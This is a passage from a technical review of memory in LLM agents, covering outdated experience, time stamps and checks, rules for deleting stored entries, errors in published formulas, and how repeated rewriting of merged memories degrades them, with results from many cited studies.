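Complete runs were the best form of memory before the change but no longer helped after it. These agents used GPT-4o, which had little success without memory, so the old records mainly erased the gains from memory. The harm was clearer with Llama 3.3 70B, which after the first change completed 50% of the purchases without memory and none when given single steps from past runs.

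Not every change has this effect. In a driving game where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the researchers reduced the engine's power twice. The GPT-4o agent with old records still succeeded in 100% of attempts after the first reduction and 90% after the second, presumably because the same strategy worked with a weaker engine.

*Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on five kinds of change. The agents kept their experience in the conversation, in a notes file, as retrieved notes or as a script with notes, and the form made no fundamental difference. Valid experience made the final task possible, but much of that gain disappeared when the experience was outdated. The agents still got the content right on their first attempt in 95% to 100% of runs, for instance by naming the correct participants. Agents that had used a tool more often relied more on their experience.

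A small experiment had the opposite result. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a shopping procedure that picks the cheapest item in each category and adds up the prices. The procedure was wrong for some tasks, such as those with a discount on a more expensive pair of items. In 32 trials, eight of them without any stored procedure, the model made none of the errors Cao predicted. All the prices and discount rules were in the prompt, whereas Yin and Du's agents could find the right button only by trying it. A stale procedure may therefore do the most harm when the agent can't see what has changed.

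### Time stamps and expiry dates

The easiest remedy is to store a date with each entry and show it to the model. Murshed gave Qwen2.5-14B the five statements that an embedding search had found for each question. The model answered 55.8% of the questions correctly without dates and 95.9% with them.

Sorting results by date without showing the model the dates can lower its accuracy. Sorting the top two by date put a current statement first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%, but the model's accuracy without visible dates fell to 32.9%. Reversing the order raised accuracy again, so the model seems to have favoured statements near the end of the list.

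Dates are less informative for procedures, because a procedure stays correct until the form or tool it uses changes, which could happen within a week or not for years. A version number for the form or tool would be more useful, if the provider publishes one.

A memory system can delete each entry after a fixed time. When GitHub (2026) introduced memory for its coding assistant Copilot, entries expired after 28 days. According to the documentation for VS Code, a code editor that includes Copilot, this limit now applies to entries that go unused. The rule needs no extra model calls, but it doesn't take into account whether anything has changed. If a form changes the day after a run, an entry from that run could mislead agents for almost four weeks. An entry for a quarterly report would expire before anyone needed it again, even if it were still correct.

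Gradual forgetting has the same weakness. In the WebShop test, an agent whose memory gave older entries less and less weight completed 20% of purchases after each change, better than with plain retrieval but far below the 85% it had reached before.

### Checking an entry before using it

The system can also store a way to check each entry. Copilot's memories include links to the lines of code that support them, and the agent checks those lines just before it uses a memory. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the whole store, but at first rejected it because of the engineering work and the cost of model calls. Checking only the few retrieved entries costs less. Such links suit facts about source code, but they are less useful for procedures learned from past runs, because a link to an old run shows only that the procedure worked then.

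Checking a procedure requires looking at the current environment. In *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), each note comes with small tests of its assumptions, which the system runs before using the note. The tests only read data, so they can't place an order or delete a file. For the kettle purchase, a test could confirm that the shop still has a get_payment_methods() function. On 678 AppWorld tasks with only irrelevant changes, the system made 3,271 checks and never suspended a valid note. When many related things changed together, the agent answered 70.8% of tasks correctly, and none of its 822 actions affected the wrong target.

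A test can find only the changes it checks for. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), Fan, Tian and colleagues had models extract the assumptions behind stored skills from the skills' documentation. Their system raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill was still valid, but with the best model it caught only 76% of the known harmful changes. Simple probes that ignored how a skill used a value had a false-positive rate of 40%.

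Checks can also run on a schedule. The system in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) tests stored web calls every six hours and flags those whose replies have lost a field or changed format. Testing on a schedule avoids a delay at the start of a task, but some of the tested calls may never be needed. The tests also cover only calls that are safe to repeat.

### Retiring an entry when it fails

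The last approach is to wait until new evidence contradicts an entry, as TEPA does. This needs no tests written in advance, but the agent has to make at least one mistake first. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed the names of an agent's tools between tasks. Memory reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's average number of actions from 154.9 to 139.9, but the number of renamed tools the agent ran into fell only from 20.4 to 19.3.

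When an action has a result that is very unlikely given the stored records, GLOVE repeats the action several times to check whether the change is lasting, then replaces the old records with the new results. In one WebShop comparison, this raised the total number of interactions from 128 to 254 after the first page change and from 136 to 419 after the second. It added almost no interactions while the page stayed the same.

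An agent often shouldn't repeat an action just to test it, for example when each repeat would place another order. In such cases, GLOVE hides the contradicted records and waits for similar situations to come up. In a test on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, waiting delayed recovery from the 26th attempt to the 32nd after one change, and from the 45th to the 54th after another.

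Outdated warnings are especially hard to remove, because an agent that obeys a warning never finds out that the warning is wrong. In FrozenLake, the first change put a hole in one square, and the second made that square safe again. An agent based on Qwen3-30B that kept only the latest result of each move completed 16 of 20 attempts after the first change and none after the second. It had learned that moving down led into a hole, and it never moved down again in 381 moves. With GLOVE, which deliberately tested suspect records, the agent completed 16 attempts after the first change and 15 after the second. Clearing the memory every 30 moves removed the false warning but also the valid records, and the agent completed only 5 attempts after the first change and 7 after the second.

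When the new evidence is a statement, the system has to recognise which old entry it contradicts. Chao and colleagues built a system in which a model compares each new remark with the old entries it might affect, including those on other subjects. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the average score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it requires extra model calls whenever a conversation ends. On requests that mentioned neither the old remark nor the new one, the system scored only 32% and 43%.

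Even matching two statements about the same person can be difficult. In Murshed's tests, a system that overwrote entries with the same full name returned the current fact first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms such as "M. Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the rate fell to 16.9%. A more flexible name matcher raised it to 71.4%, or 83.1% when the system also applied the matcher to the question. Past runs are even harder to match, because a redesigned form may make two steps of a run wrong and leave the other seven correct.

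## Deleting entries

TEPA retires an entry once enough later runs have failed with it. Other systems delete an entry when it is old, when the agent seldom retrieves it, or when the store is full. When a system admits an entry, the only evidence is how the original run went. By the time it considers deletion, there are often also results from using the entry on other tasks. But a deleted entry can't help with future tasks.

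### Deletion rules

The simplest rule is first in, first out. Once the store reaches its size limit, the system deletes the oldest entry each time it adds a new one. Common variants delete the entry the agent has retrieved least recently or least often.

Xiong and colleagues tested a rule based on recent retrievals, with no size limit. Let f(t) be the number of times the agent has retrieved an entry by task t, and let t′ be an earlier task. The system deletes the entry if

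f(t) − f(t′) ≤ α.

For the health-records agent, t′ is 200 tasks before t and α is 0, so the system deletes every entry that the agent hasn't retrieved in the last 200 tasks. For the driving and intrusion agents, the window is 300 tasks and α is 1, so the system keeps only entries that the agent has retrieved at least twice in that window.

Low-success deletion removes an entry if the agent did poorly on runs with that entry in its prompt. An evaluator scores each later run 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the system averages the scores of all the runs that used the entry. It deletes the entry if the average is at or below a threshold β, but only after about five retrievals, because one or two failures may be bad luck. Xiong and colleagues set β to 0.5 for intrusion detection. For health records, they used 0.7 when the scores were based on the correct answers and 0.3 when a language model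 assigned them. For driving, they averaged the distance from the correct route and deleted an entry if that average exceeded 5, twice the limit for adding an entry.

A system can also combine the two rules. Suppose the booking agent's store holds these four entries:

| Entry | Age in tasks | Retrievals in the last 200 tasks | Successful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room in Leeds | 900 | 40 | 135 of 150 |
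| Projector | 700 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Room in York | 300 | 25 | 9 of 30 |
| Catering | 250 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

If the store is full, the first-in, first-out rule deletes the Leeds run, the most useful of the four. Deleting every entry that hasn't been retrieved recently removes the projector and catering runs. Low-success deletion with β = 0.5 removes only the York run; it keeps the catering run because the agent has used it just twice. Deleting entries that meet either of the last two conditions leaves only the Leeds run, while requiring both conditions deletes nothing.

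Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, weighs many such facts at once. The system, TraceRetain, gives each entry the score

s = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a feature of the entry, such as its age, and each w is a weight. When the store exceeds its limit, the system deletes the entries with the lowest scores.

### Two errors in the published formulas

In the 2025 version of Xiong and colleagues' study, the combined rule is a product of two conditions, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The system deletes an entry when the product is 1, which requires both conditions to hold. The combined rule should therefore delete fewer entries than either condition alone, but in the reported results it left the smallest store in all six settings tested. On health records, with verdicts based on the correct answers, the store ended with 302 entries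 under the retrieval rule, 784 under the low-success rule and 248 under the combined rule.

The product therefore seems to be a mistake, and the experiments probably deleted an entry if either condition held. Ida (2026) states the rule with "or" in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of Japanese slides about the study's 2026 version.

The 2025 version also wrongly states that the retrieval rule limits the store to at most α(t′ − t)K entries, where K is the number of entries the agent retrieves per task. Because t′ comes before t, this limit can't be positive. With α = 0, as on health records, the limit is zero.

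Counting retrievals gives a correct limit. In a window of T = t − t′ tasks, the agent makes at most KT retrievals. An entry stays only if it accounts for at least α + 1 of them, so the number of entries left after a deletion is at most

KT / (α + 1).

This limit is 4 × 200 / 1 = 800 for the health-records agent and 3 × 300 / 2 = 450 for the intrusion agent. Up to T new entries can then join the store before the next deletion. Raising α makes the rule stricter and lowers the limit.

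For the driving agent, the limit is 1 × 300 / 2 = 150. The last deletion would come after 1,800 of the 2,000 scenes, so the store could end with at most 150 + 200 = 350 entries, but Xiong and colleagues report 467. Their software may have spared recent entries, which would be sensible, since the system would otherwise delete newly admitted runs before the agent had a chance to retrieve them.

### Accurate and inaccurate verdicts

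Xiong and colleagues combined the deletion rules with two of their admission filters, the ground-truth and language-model filters. Low-success deletion used verdicts from the same evaluator that admitted runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the final number of entries in brackets.

| Evaluator | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
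| Ground truth | None | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Ground truth | Few retrievals | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Ground truth | Low success | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| Ground truth | Combined | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Language model | None | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Language model | Few retrievals | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
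| Language model | Low success | 32.04 (1,818) | 34.02 (1,019) | 53.08 (1,115) |
| Language model | Combined | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

Low-success deletion helped when the verdicts were accurate. The health-records agent answered about 90 more of its 2,392 questions correctly, and the intrusion agent got about 52 more of its 1,200 cases right. The driving agent got only about 17 more of its 2,000 scenes right, which could easily be chance. On health records, the combined rule kept the whole gain with a quarter of the entries. On intrusion detection, it reduced the store to 82 entries, fewer than the 100 the store started with, and lost nearly all the gain.

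Deleting entries with few retrievals shrank the stores by 60% to 85% but changed the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. Many entries were evidently redundant, at least for these sequences of tasks.

When the verdicts came from the language model, low-success deletion lowered the success rate by 3 points on driving and by nearly 8 on intrusion detection. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the language model had too little knowledge of these tasks and that its verdicts sometimes led the system to delete helpful examples. On health records, where the verdict was only the agent's own signal that it had finished, accuracy rose by less than a point.

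The intrusion store also ended with more entries with deletion (1,115) than without it (1,083). The judge must therefore have approved at least 1,015 runs, compared with 983 without deletion, although the number of correct answers fell from 728 to about 637. Low-success deletion seems to have filled the store with runs that the judge approved, whether or not they were correct. Ida suggests a loop of this kind, in which runs that match a judge's preferences pass the filter, and the agent then imitates them and produces more runs that pass.

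A judge that approves nearly everything has a different effect. In the database experiment of Asadolahi and colleagues, the agent marked 90% of its correct runs and 76% of its wrong ones as correct. Suppose the same judge oversees two entries. Runs that use the good one succeed 80% of the time, and runs that use the bad one succeed 20% of the time. Their average verdicts would be

good entry: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.872

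bad entry: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.788

A gap of 60 percentage points has shrunk to about 8, and both averages are far above a threshold of 0.5, so on average the system would delete neither entry. A threshold between 0.788 and 0.872 could in principle separate them, but only after a great many uses.

Training a better judge may not take much data. Ida reports that Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 300 labelled runs in the 2026 version. When the fine-tuned judge decided which runs to add to memory, the driving agent's success rate was 47.4%, compared with 40.0% using the same model before fine-tuning and 51.0% using the ground-truth filter. Such a judge could also provide the verdicts used for deletion.

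The 2026 results Ida reports for accurate verdicts mostly agree with the earlier ones. Deleting low-success entries raised accuracy from 38.67% to 42.06% on health records and from 85.40% to 89.60% on intrusion detection. (The intrusion test seems to have changed, since its starting accuracy was 63% in the earlier version.) Deleting entries with few retrievals saves space, but this time it lowered the intrusion agent's accuracy by 4.6 points.

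The new version also includes an artificial task in which the agent predicts the output of a hidden linear function. Every form of deletion lowered the success rate on this task, from 70.95% to 69.80% with low-success deletion and to 66.58% with the combined rule. Each admitted example is a nearly correct measurement of the same function, so deleting examples probably just removes information.

### Correct entries that mislead

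With the ground-truth filter, every entry on health records and intrusion detection had passed a comparison with the correct answer, yet deleting some of them helped. Xiong and colleagues explain this with what they call misaligned experience replay, in which a run that looks correct is of little use as an example, or even misleads the agent.

For instance, suppose an employee once asked for a room for six in Leeds, and the agent took the first room in the list. The room happened to have six seats, so even a strict admission filter had no reason to reject the run. The next employee asks for a room for ten in almost the same words, so the agent retrieves the old run, again takes the first room, and books one that is too small. Low-success deletion can remove the old run, since bookings that follow it will often fail.

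To look for such entries, the researchers found, for each task, the retrieved entry that most resembled the agent's output. They then grouped the tasks by whether the system later deleted that entry. New tasks resembled the old ones about equally in both groups, but the agent's outputs resembled the deleted entries much less than the surviving ones. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the agent couldn't follow the deleted examples and had to rely more on its own reasoning.

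The low output similarity may also be partly a result of how low-success deletion chooses entries. The rule selects entries whose later runs failed. If a stored run is correct and a later run on a similar task is wrong, their outputs will tend to differ, whatever caused the mistake. Ida also points out that the experiments don't separate bad retrieval from bad entries. In the booking example, a search that compared the number of people would not have offered the old run to the second employee, and the system could have kept it for other requests for six people.

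The comparison with error-free memory, in which the agent sees the correct routes instead of the stored ones, gives some independent support for deletion. The driving agent overtook its error-free version after about 1,000 scenes with deletion, compared with about 2,000 without it, so the surviving entries seem to have been especially useful examples. Driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same overall trends for deletion as tests with GPT-4o-mini.

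Low-success deletion can also remove a helpful entry. Suppose an entry raises the success rate on a difficult kind of question from 10% to 40%. With β = 0.5, the system deletes it but keeps a useless entry that the agent retrieves mainly for easy questions. To measure an entry's contribution, the system would have to run similar tasks without it. The scores are even less informative when several entries share a prompt. The health-records agent retrieves four entries at a time, and a good one gets a 0 whenever the other three cause the agent to fail.

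### Changing tasks and limited space

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when the mix of tasks changes. They sorted the health-records questions into three clusters by embedding similarity, and did the same for the driving scenes using the agent's own similarity measure. The agents then worked through one cluster at a time.

The change did little damage overall. The driving agent with the ground-truth filter and no deletion even did better than the reference agent, which used combined deletion on the original mix. On health records, low-success deletion alone did worse than the combined rule. Xiong and colleagues suggest that deleting entries with few recent retrievals helps keep performance stable when tasks shift.

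This is easier than dealing with an environment that changes. The hospital database stayed the same, so every old entry remained as correct as before. The search probably also skipped most entries from an earlier cluster, because they were less similar to the new questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same rules would work after a booking form is redesigned.

Another test limited the health-records store to 100 entries, its initial size. After each task, the system deleted entries with few recent retrievals. If the store was still too large, it removed the entry with the lowest average success. The agent did better than with a fixed store of 100 entries. Both stores had the same limit, so the gain came from replacing entries rather than storing more of them. On the driving task, when the verdicts were accurate, raising the limit gradually brought performance closer to that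 of an unlimited store.

If space is very tight, merging entries may work better than choosing which to keep. Kang (2026), in *Retain or Consolidate?*, found this in tests of memory for long conversations, although keeping selected entries worked better when the limits were loose. However, merging requires a model to rewrite the text, while deletion leaves the wording of the remaining entries unchanged. Zhang, in *Useful memories become faulty*, reports that repeated rewriting sometimes left agents worse off than if they had no memory.

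### How quickly a rule reacts

Like TEPA's reliability estimate, a lifetime average changes slowly once an entry has a long record. Suppose an entry has led to 20 successes in a row when the booking form changes and every later run with it fails. After n failures, its average is

20 / (20 + n).

The average falls to 0.5 only when n = 20. An agent that uses the entry twice a day would keep failing for ten days. The system would need nine failures to delete the entry with the health-records threshold of 0.7, and 47 with the threshold of 0.3.

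If the system averages only the last five uses, three failures are enough, because two successes and three failures average 0.4. An entry could keep a good average from earlier questions, which may partly explain why low-success deletion alone did worse than the combined rule after the health-records questions changed.

A short window has its own cost, because good entries also have bad weeks. Consider an entry whose runs succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another. The chance of at most two successes in five uses is

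0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058.

A single window of five uses has about a 6% chance of falling below the threshold. Over 100 uses, divided into 20 separate windows, the chance that at least one falls below it is about 70%, and higher still if the system checks after every use. A window of 20 uses lowers the chance to about 0.3% per window, but the system then needs ten failures to detect the change.

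A lifetime average carries a similar risk when an entry has few uses. If the system first checks an entry after five uses, the same good entry has a 6% chance of deletion with β = 0.5 and a 26% chance with β = 0.7. Developers can reduce both kinds of mistake by checking what caused the failures as well as counting them. An error message about a missing button is better evidence that a form has changed than three failures for unrelated reasons.

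### A learned score under a size limit

Reddy asked whether a more elaborate method of choosing what to delete improves an agent under a fixed memory limit. TraceRetain's features include whether the run succeeded, its age, how often and how recently the agent retrieved it, how closely it duplicates other entries, and how later runs went.

An example with made-up weights shows how the score differs from first in, first out. Success has a weight of 2, redundancy −1 and age −0.5, and redundancy and age range from 0 to 1.

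| Entry | Success | Redundancy | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New failed run | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Success that nearly duplicates others | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Old, unusual success | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |

First in, first out would delete the old, unusual success. The score deletes the failed run.

Reddy chose the weights for one version by hand. For the other, an automatic search tried different weights on 20 tasks and kept those that did well on success, number of steps and retrieval precision. Neither version needs extra language model calls to score entries.

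The agent, based on GPT-5-mini, did chores in ALFWorld. It retrieved up to five past runs at a time from a store limited to 50 entries. The system stored both failed and successful runs. The table gives the number of tasks completed in ordinary use. The results for 100 tasks are averages over two sequences.

| Memory | 100 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 182 |
| Unlimited | 97.5 | 192 |
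| First in, first out | 96.0 | 190 |
| Score with hand-set weights | 97.5 | 190 |
| Score with learned weights | 96.0 | 192 |

Memory clearly helped, but the choice of deletion rule made no clear difference. On one of the sequences, deleting entries at random gave 96 successes, the same as deleting the least recently retrieved ones. Underlying success rates from 90% to 98% fit a count of 96 out of 100 reasonably well (this range is the 95% confidence interval). The differences between deletion rules were all small enough to fall within such intervals.

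A good rule could improve little here because the agent completed nearly every task with memory, so nearly every entry was a success. ALFWorld's chores are also so similar that any 50 recent runs will usually include something relevant. Developers whose agents do simple, repetitive work can therefore limit the store with the simplest rule and lose little, but they can't infer much from this result about a store with many bad entries.

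Reddy therefore made one by having the system add three false entries after each real run. Each false entry had the real run's task description but the contents of a failed attempt, so 75% of new entries were noise. The table shows the results for 100 tasks. Precision is the share of retrieved entries that record a successful run on a sufficiently similar task. The first figure in the precision column comes from the same sequence of tasks without the false entries.

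| Memory | Tasks completed with noise | Precision before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | – |
| Unlimited | 95 | 20.2% → 12.4% |
| First in, first out | 94 | 15.8% → 3.8% |
| Score with hand-set weights | 96 | 16.1% → 15.4% |
| Score with learned weights | 97 | 16.9% → 16.6% |

The unlimited store grew to 400 entries. The entries retrieved from it were the most similar to the current task, with cosine similarity averaging 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the learned score. The false entries had the same wording as real tasks, so similarity search could not separate the two. First-in, first-out deletion kept the latest 50 entries, of which only 12 or 13 were real runs. A rule that penalises failures can fill nearly all 50 places with successes.

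The difference in precision is large, but the test favours the score. Precision counts every failed run as irrelevant, the score penalises failed runs, and the search for the score's weights rewarded precision. Reddy acknowledges that the test was built to stress the features the score uses. Reddy did not compare the score with a filter that excluded failed runs, which would have kept out every false entry without any scoring. In practice, bad entries are often harder to recognise because an evaluator has marked them as successes.

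The effect on the agent's work was also small. The best and worst forms of memory differed by three tasks out of 100, again within the confidence intervals. In a task-by-task comparison with the agent without memory, the agent with the learned score gained ten tasks and lost one, which is unlikely to be chance. The same comparison was inconclusive for the unlimited store and for first-in, first-out deletion, but this doesn't show that the learned score was better than either.

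Even precision was a poor guide to success. In another test, the agent built its store on 100 ordinary tasks, then attempted 50 new ones of the same kinds without changing the store. The unlimited store had the highest precision, 45.2%, but the agent completed 47 tasks with it, compared with 48 or 49 using the stores with limits and 39 without memory.

Reddy also presents a smaller store as a way to reduce computation. Every kind of memory shortened the runs. On the 50 new tasks, the agent averaged 21 steps without memory, 10.8 with the unlimited store and 9.5 with the learned score. It is less certain that deletion itself reduces computation, because an embedding search can compare a task with 200 vectors as easily as with 50, and either way at most five entries enter the prompt. A size limit helps more when a language model has to read the whole store or a person has to review it.

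### Deleting lessons

The same rules can apply to lessons. ReMe, the system Cao and colleagues built, records how often the agent has retrieved each lesson (f) and how many of those tasks it completed (u). It deletes the lesson if

u / f ≤ 0.5, once f ≥ 5.

To measure how much each part of the system contributed, the researchers had an agent based on Qwen3-8B attempt 150 tasks four times each. The tasks came from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model has to call software functions correctly over several turns. The table gives the average success rate and the percentage of tasks the agent completed at least once.

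| System | Average success | At least one success in four |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from every run | 40.83 | 62.00 |
| Lessons from successful runs only | 44.33 | 64.66 |
| Also retries failed tasks | 45.00 | 64.66 |
| Also deletes low-success lessons | 45.17 | 68.00 |

Filtering new lessons raised the average success rate far more than deleting old ones. Deletion added 0.17 points, or about one success in 600 attempts, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of the full system. But the number of tasks with at least one success rose from 97 to 102, well above that variation. The agent had almost the same total number of successes, spread over more tasks. This is a real improvement for a user who can check the results and try again, but someone who gets only one attempt would notice almost no difference.

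Cao and colleagues take the result as evidence that an agent has to discard outdated lessons when its environment changes. The experiment didn't test that, because the tasks and functions stayed the same. The deletions probably removed lessons that were poor from the start.

On AppWorld, ReMe's average success rate rose from 17.06% to 24.70% when the system could update its store during the test. The updates included new lessons as well as deletions, so the result doesn't isolate what deletion adds.

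### When deletion is worth the risk

Deleting entries with low success rates is most likely to improve performance when a test or another accurate evaluator judges each run and the agent uses the same entries often. If most entries are correct and many describe nearly the same task, deletion mainly saves space, and a simple rule for choosing what to delete is usually enough. If the evaluator is unreliable, it is safer to delete only unused entries or to improve the evaluator first.

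Rarely used entries are the hardest case. Suppose one task in 500 is a refund to a closed bank account, and a single stored run covers the procedure. The chance that no such task comes up in a window of 200 is

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A rule that deletes every entry not retrieved recently would therefore delete this run at the first check about two times out of three. These refunds are only 0.2% of the work, so average success would hardly change, and a benchmark that counts every task equally would not reveal the loss. But the loss would matter a great deal if a wrong refund were expensive.

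A plausible deletion rule can remove many entries that should be kept. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) reports a test of one such rule on facts about patients. The rule removed archived facts whose status was neither "ongoing" nor "historical", but always kept diagnoses. It removed 26.4% of the store, including 83.4% of the facts labelled safe to forget, but only 42.3% of the removed facts had that label. It also removed 264 of the 617 facts that the system was never supposed to forget. Patient facts differ from records of past tasks, but a rule based on age or status could similarly delete a rare but important procedure.

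Developers can protect some entries from automatic deletion, for example those about payments or safety. They can also archive entries instead of deleting them, as TEPA does. Archived entries still take up storage, but text needs little space, and archiving keeps most of the benefit of deletion because the agent no longer retrieves those entries.

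## Rewriting and merging entries

A system can have a model rewrite several entries as a single, more general text instead of deleting them. Researchers call this consolidation. The booking agent's thirty records of uneventful Leeds bookings might become one paragraph on how to fill in the form.

The main reason to consolidate entries is that a store of past runs grows with every task, while the context window doesn't. Merging can also combine facts from separate runs. One run may reveal that the room list stays empty until the user picks a building, and another that the list leaves out rooms under repair. A merged entry can include both facts and drop the names and dates that matter for only one booking.

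The danger is that each rewrite may lose something. For illustration, suppose a rewrite keeps any given detail with a probability of 99%, independently of earlier rewrites. If the system rewrites its text after each of 400 runs, the chance that a detail from the first run survives is

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018.

If it rewrites the text once every 100 runs, the chance is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, assuming a rewrite covering 100 runs loses no more than one covering a single run.

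### Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE

The system in *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) turns past runs into workflows, which are routines without the details of a particular task. A model reads one or more runs and extracts the steps they have in common. For the booking form, a workflow might be "pick {building}, open the calendar, pick {date}, pick {room}". In the offline version, the system writes all its workflows in advance and uses the same set for every test task. In the online version, it derives new workflows w(t) from task t and adds them to the memory M(t):

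M(t+1) = M(t) + {w(t)}

The older workflows stay unchanged, so the text grows but the model doesn't keep rewording it. The system's developers reported that workflows raised the success rate on WebArena by 51.1% relative to their baseline.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) describes a system that keeps one document of strategies and code, which a model rewrites in full after each task. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% once it had stored a Python program that finds the answer. One short program covers every case of this game, but few kinds of work are so uniform.

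Rewriting the whole document can erase useful information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports that on AppWorld, the model behind Dynamic Cheatsheet tended to compress a long document into a much shorter, less informative one. In one update, the document shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%. The researchers call this context collapse. Their system, ACE, avoids full rewrites. One model reviews each run, a second proposes small changes to a list of separate entries, and ordinary code applies the changes. They reported an average improvement of 10.6% over other methods on agent tasks.

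### Merged entries against separate ones

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these three systems with a much simpler store, which holds a separate summary of each past run that no model merges or revises. At test time, every system puts its whole memory into the prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed, out of 48 on ALFWorld and 100 on AppWorld. One version of ACE had access to correct answers while it built its memory.

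| Test and model | No memory | Separate summaries | ACE with correct answers | ACE | Workflows | Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 57 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
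| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

On ALFWorld, whose repetitive chores suit this kind of memory, the separate summaries did best with all three models. The researchers repeated the tests of the two GPT models four times, and the summaries still did much better.

The AppWorld results are less clear. ACE did best with two of the models. With Qwen3.5-27B, the version of ACE that saw correct answers beat the separate summaries by three tasks. With Haiku, ordinary ACE completed 74 tasks, compared with 66 using all the summaries and 70 using the best of several smaller or filtered sets. These leads are small, as are most of the differences in the other direction.

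The simple store also contains model-written summaries, so the results aren't evidence against summarising itself. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues and by Allard and colleagues, lessons that a model wrote once and never revised did better than raw trajectories. The problems seem to start when a model combines runs or revises earlier text.

On WebShop, more experience made the workflow memory worse. With workflows from 8 example runs, an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini had a success rate of 0.64 on 50 new shopping tasks. With 128 examples, the rate fell to 0.20, the same as without memory, although every example was a perfect purchase. An agent that read the past runs themselves showed no such decline.

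One bad workflow can cause much of the harm. In a separate test, removing a workflow that led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now" raised its success rate. The researchers describe the WebShop decline as collapse by accretion, meaning that harmful entries piled up. The decline is therefore weak evidence that repeated rewriting damages good entries. It also depends on the model. With their full sets of workflows, GPT-5-mini and Haiku both earned higher average scores on WebShop than they did without memory.

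### How the text gets worse

In a long experiment on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 first condensed 768 successful runs into ten entries. The much weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote the whole memory 200 times, taking six more runs into account each time. An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 chores with the original ten entries, 22 with the final version, and 19 without memory. Two smaller agents did best after 20 rewrites, completing 35 chores each, then fell to 15 and 16, about the same as without memory.

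After 20 rewrites, the memory still held 42 fairly distinct pieces of advice. One was that an agent can cool an object at the fridge while holding it, without putting it inside. After 200 rewrites, that advice was gone. Of the 38 remaining entries, two were identical and 21 contained an instruction to light every target with the desk lamp, which matters for only one of the six types of chore.

In another run of this kind, a single update merged 50 entries into one, and the number of chores the Qwen3.5-27B agent completed fell from 37 to 24. A stronger model might have rewritten the text more carefully, so these runs are better evidence of the kind of damage to expect than of how large it is likely to be.

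Zhang and colleagues attribute such damage to three causes. To study the causes, they built ARC-AGI Stream, a set of puzzles in which a model writes a program to transform a coloured grid. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring them. The researchers know which rule produced each puzzle, so they can tell when a model merges puzzles that don't belong together.

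The first cause is wrong grouping. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate after every batch of puzzles, it routinely merged different types. In one test, it went through 19 puzzles ten times, with the correct programs available, and updated its memory after each puzzle. The puzzles covered all six rules, but the final memory contained a single entry, about finding a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. It looked for a frame, kept only the objects strictly inside it and produced an empty grid. It got none of the puzzle's ten test grids right with this memory, but all ten without memory.

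A merged entry can also lose the conditions under which it applies. The desk lamp is needed for chores that involve examining something under it, but the rewritten entries used the word "always". In ScienceWorld, the researchers compared separate memories for each of 15 tasks with a single memory that accumulated lessons from all of them. The combined memory ended 203 points behind in total score. According to a model's review of the entries, overgeneralised ones accumulated about five times as fast in the combined memory, and useless ones about twenty times as fast.

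The third cause, overfitting, occurs when the past tasks are too similar. After repeated updates on puzzles with the same selection rule, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Its memory described details of the puzzles it had seen instead of a method for solving others. Similarly, a booking agent that had worked only with the Leeds office could learn that the meeting room is always on the second floor.

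Failed runs can add false rules to memory. In one test, GPT-5.4 updated its memory from both correct and failed programs. Some of the failed programs contained a line that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model treated this recurring mistake as a deliberate technique and wrote instructions for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, although no puzzle required this. Two of the five entries in the final memory described this false rule.

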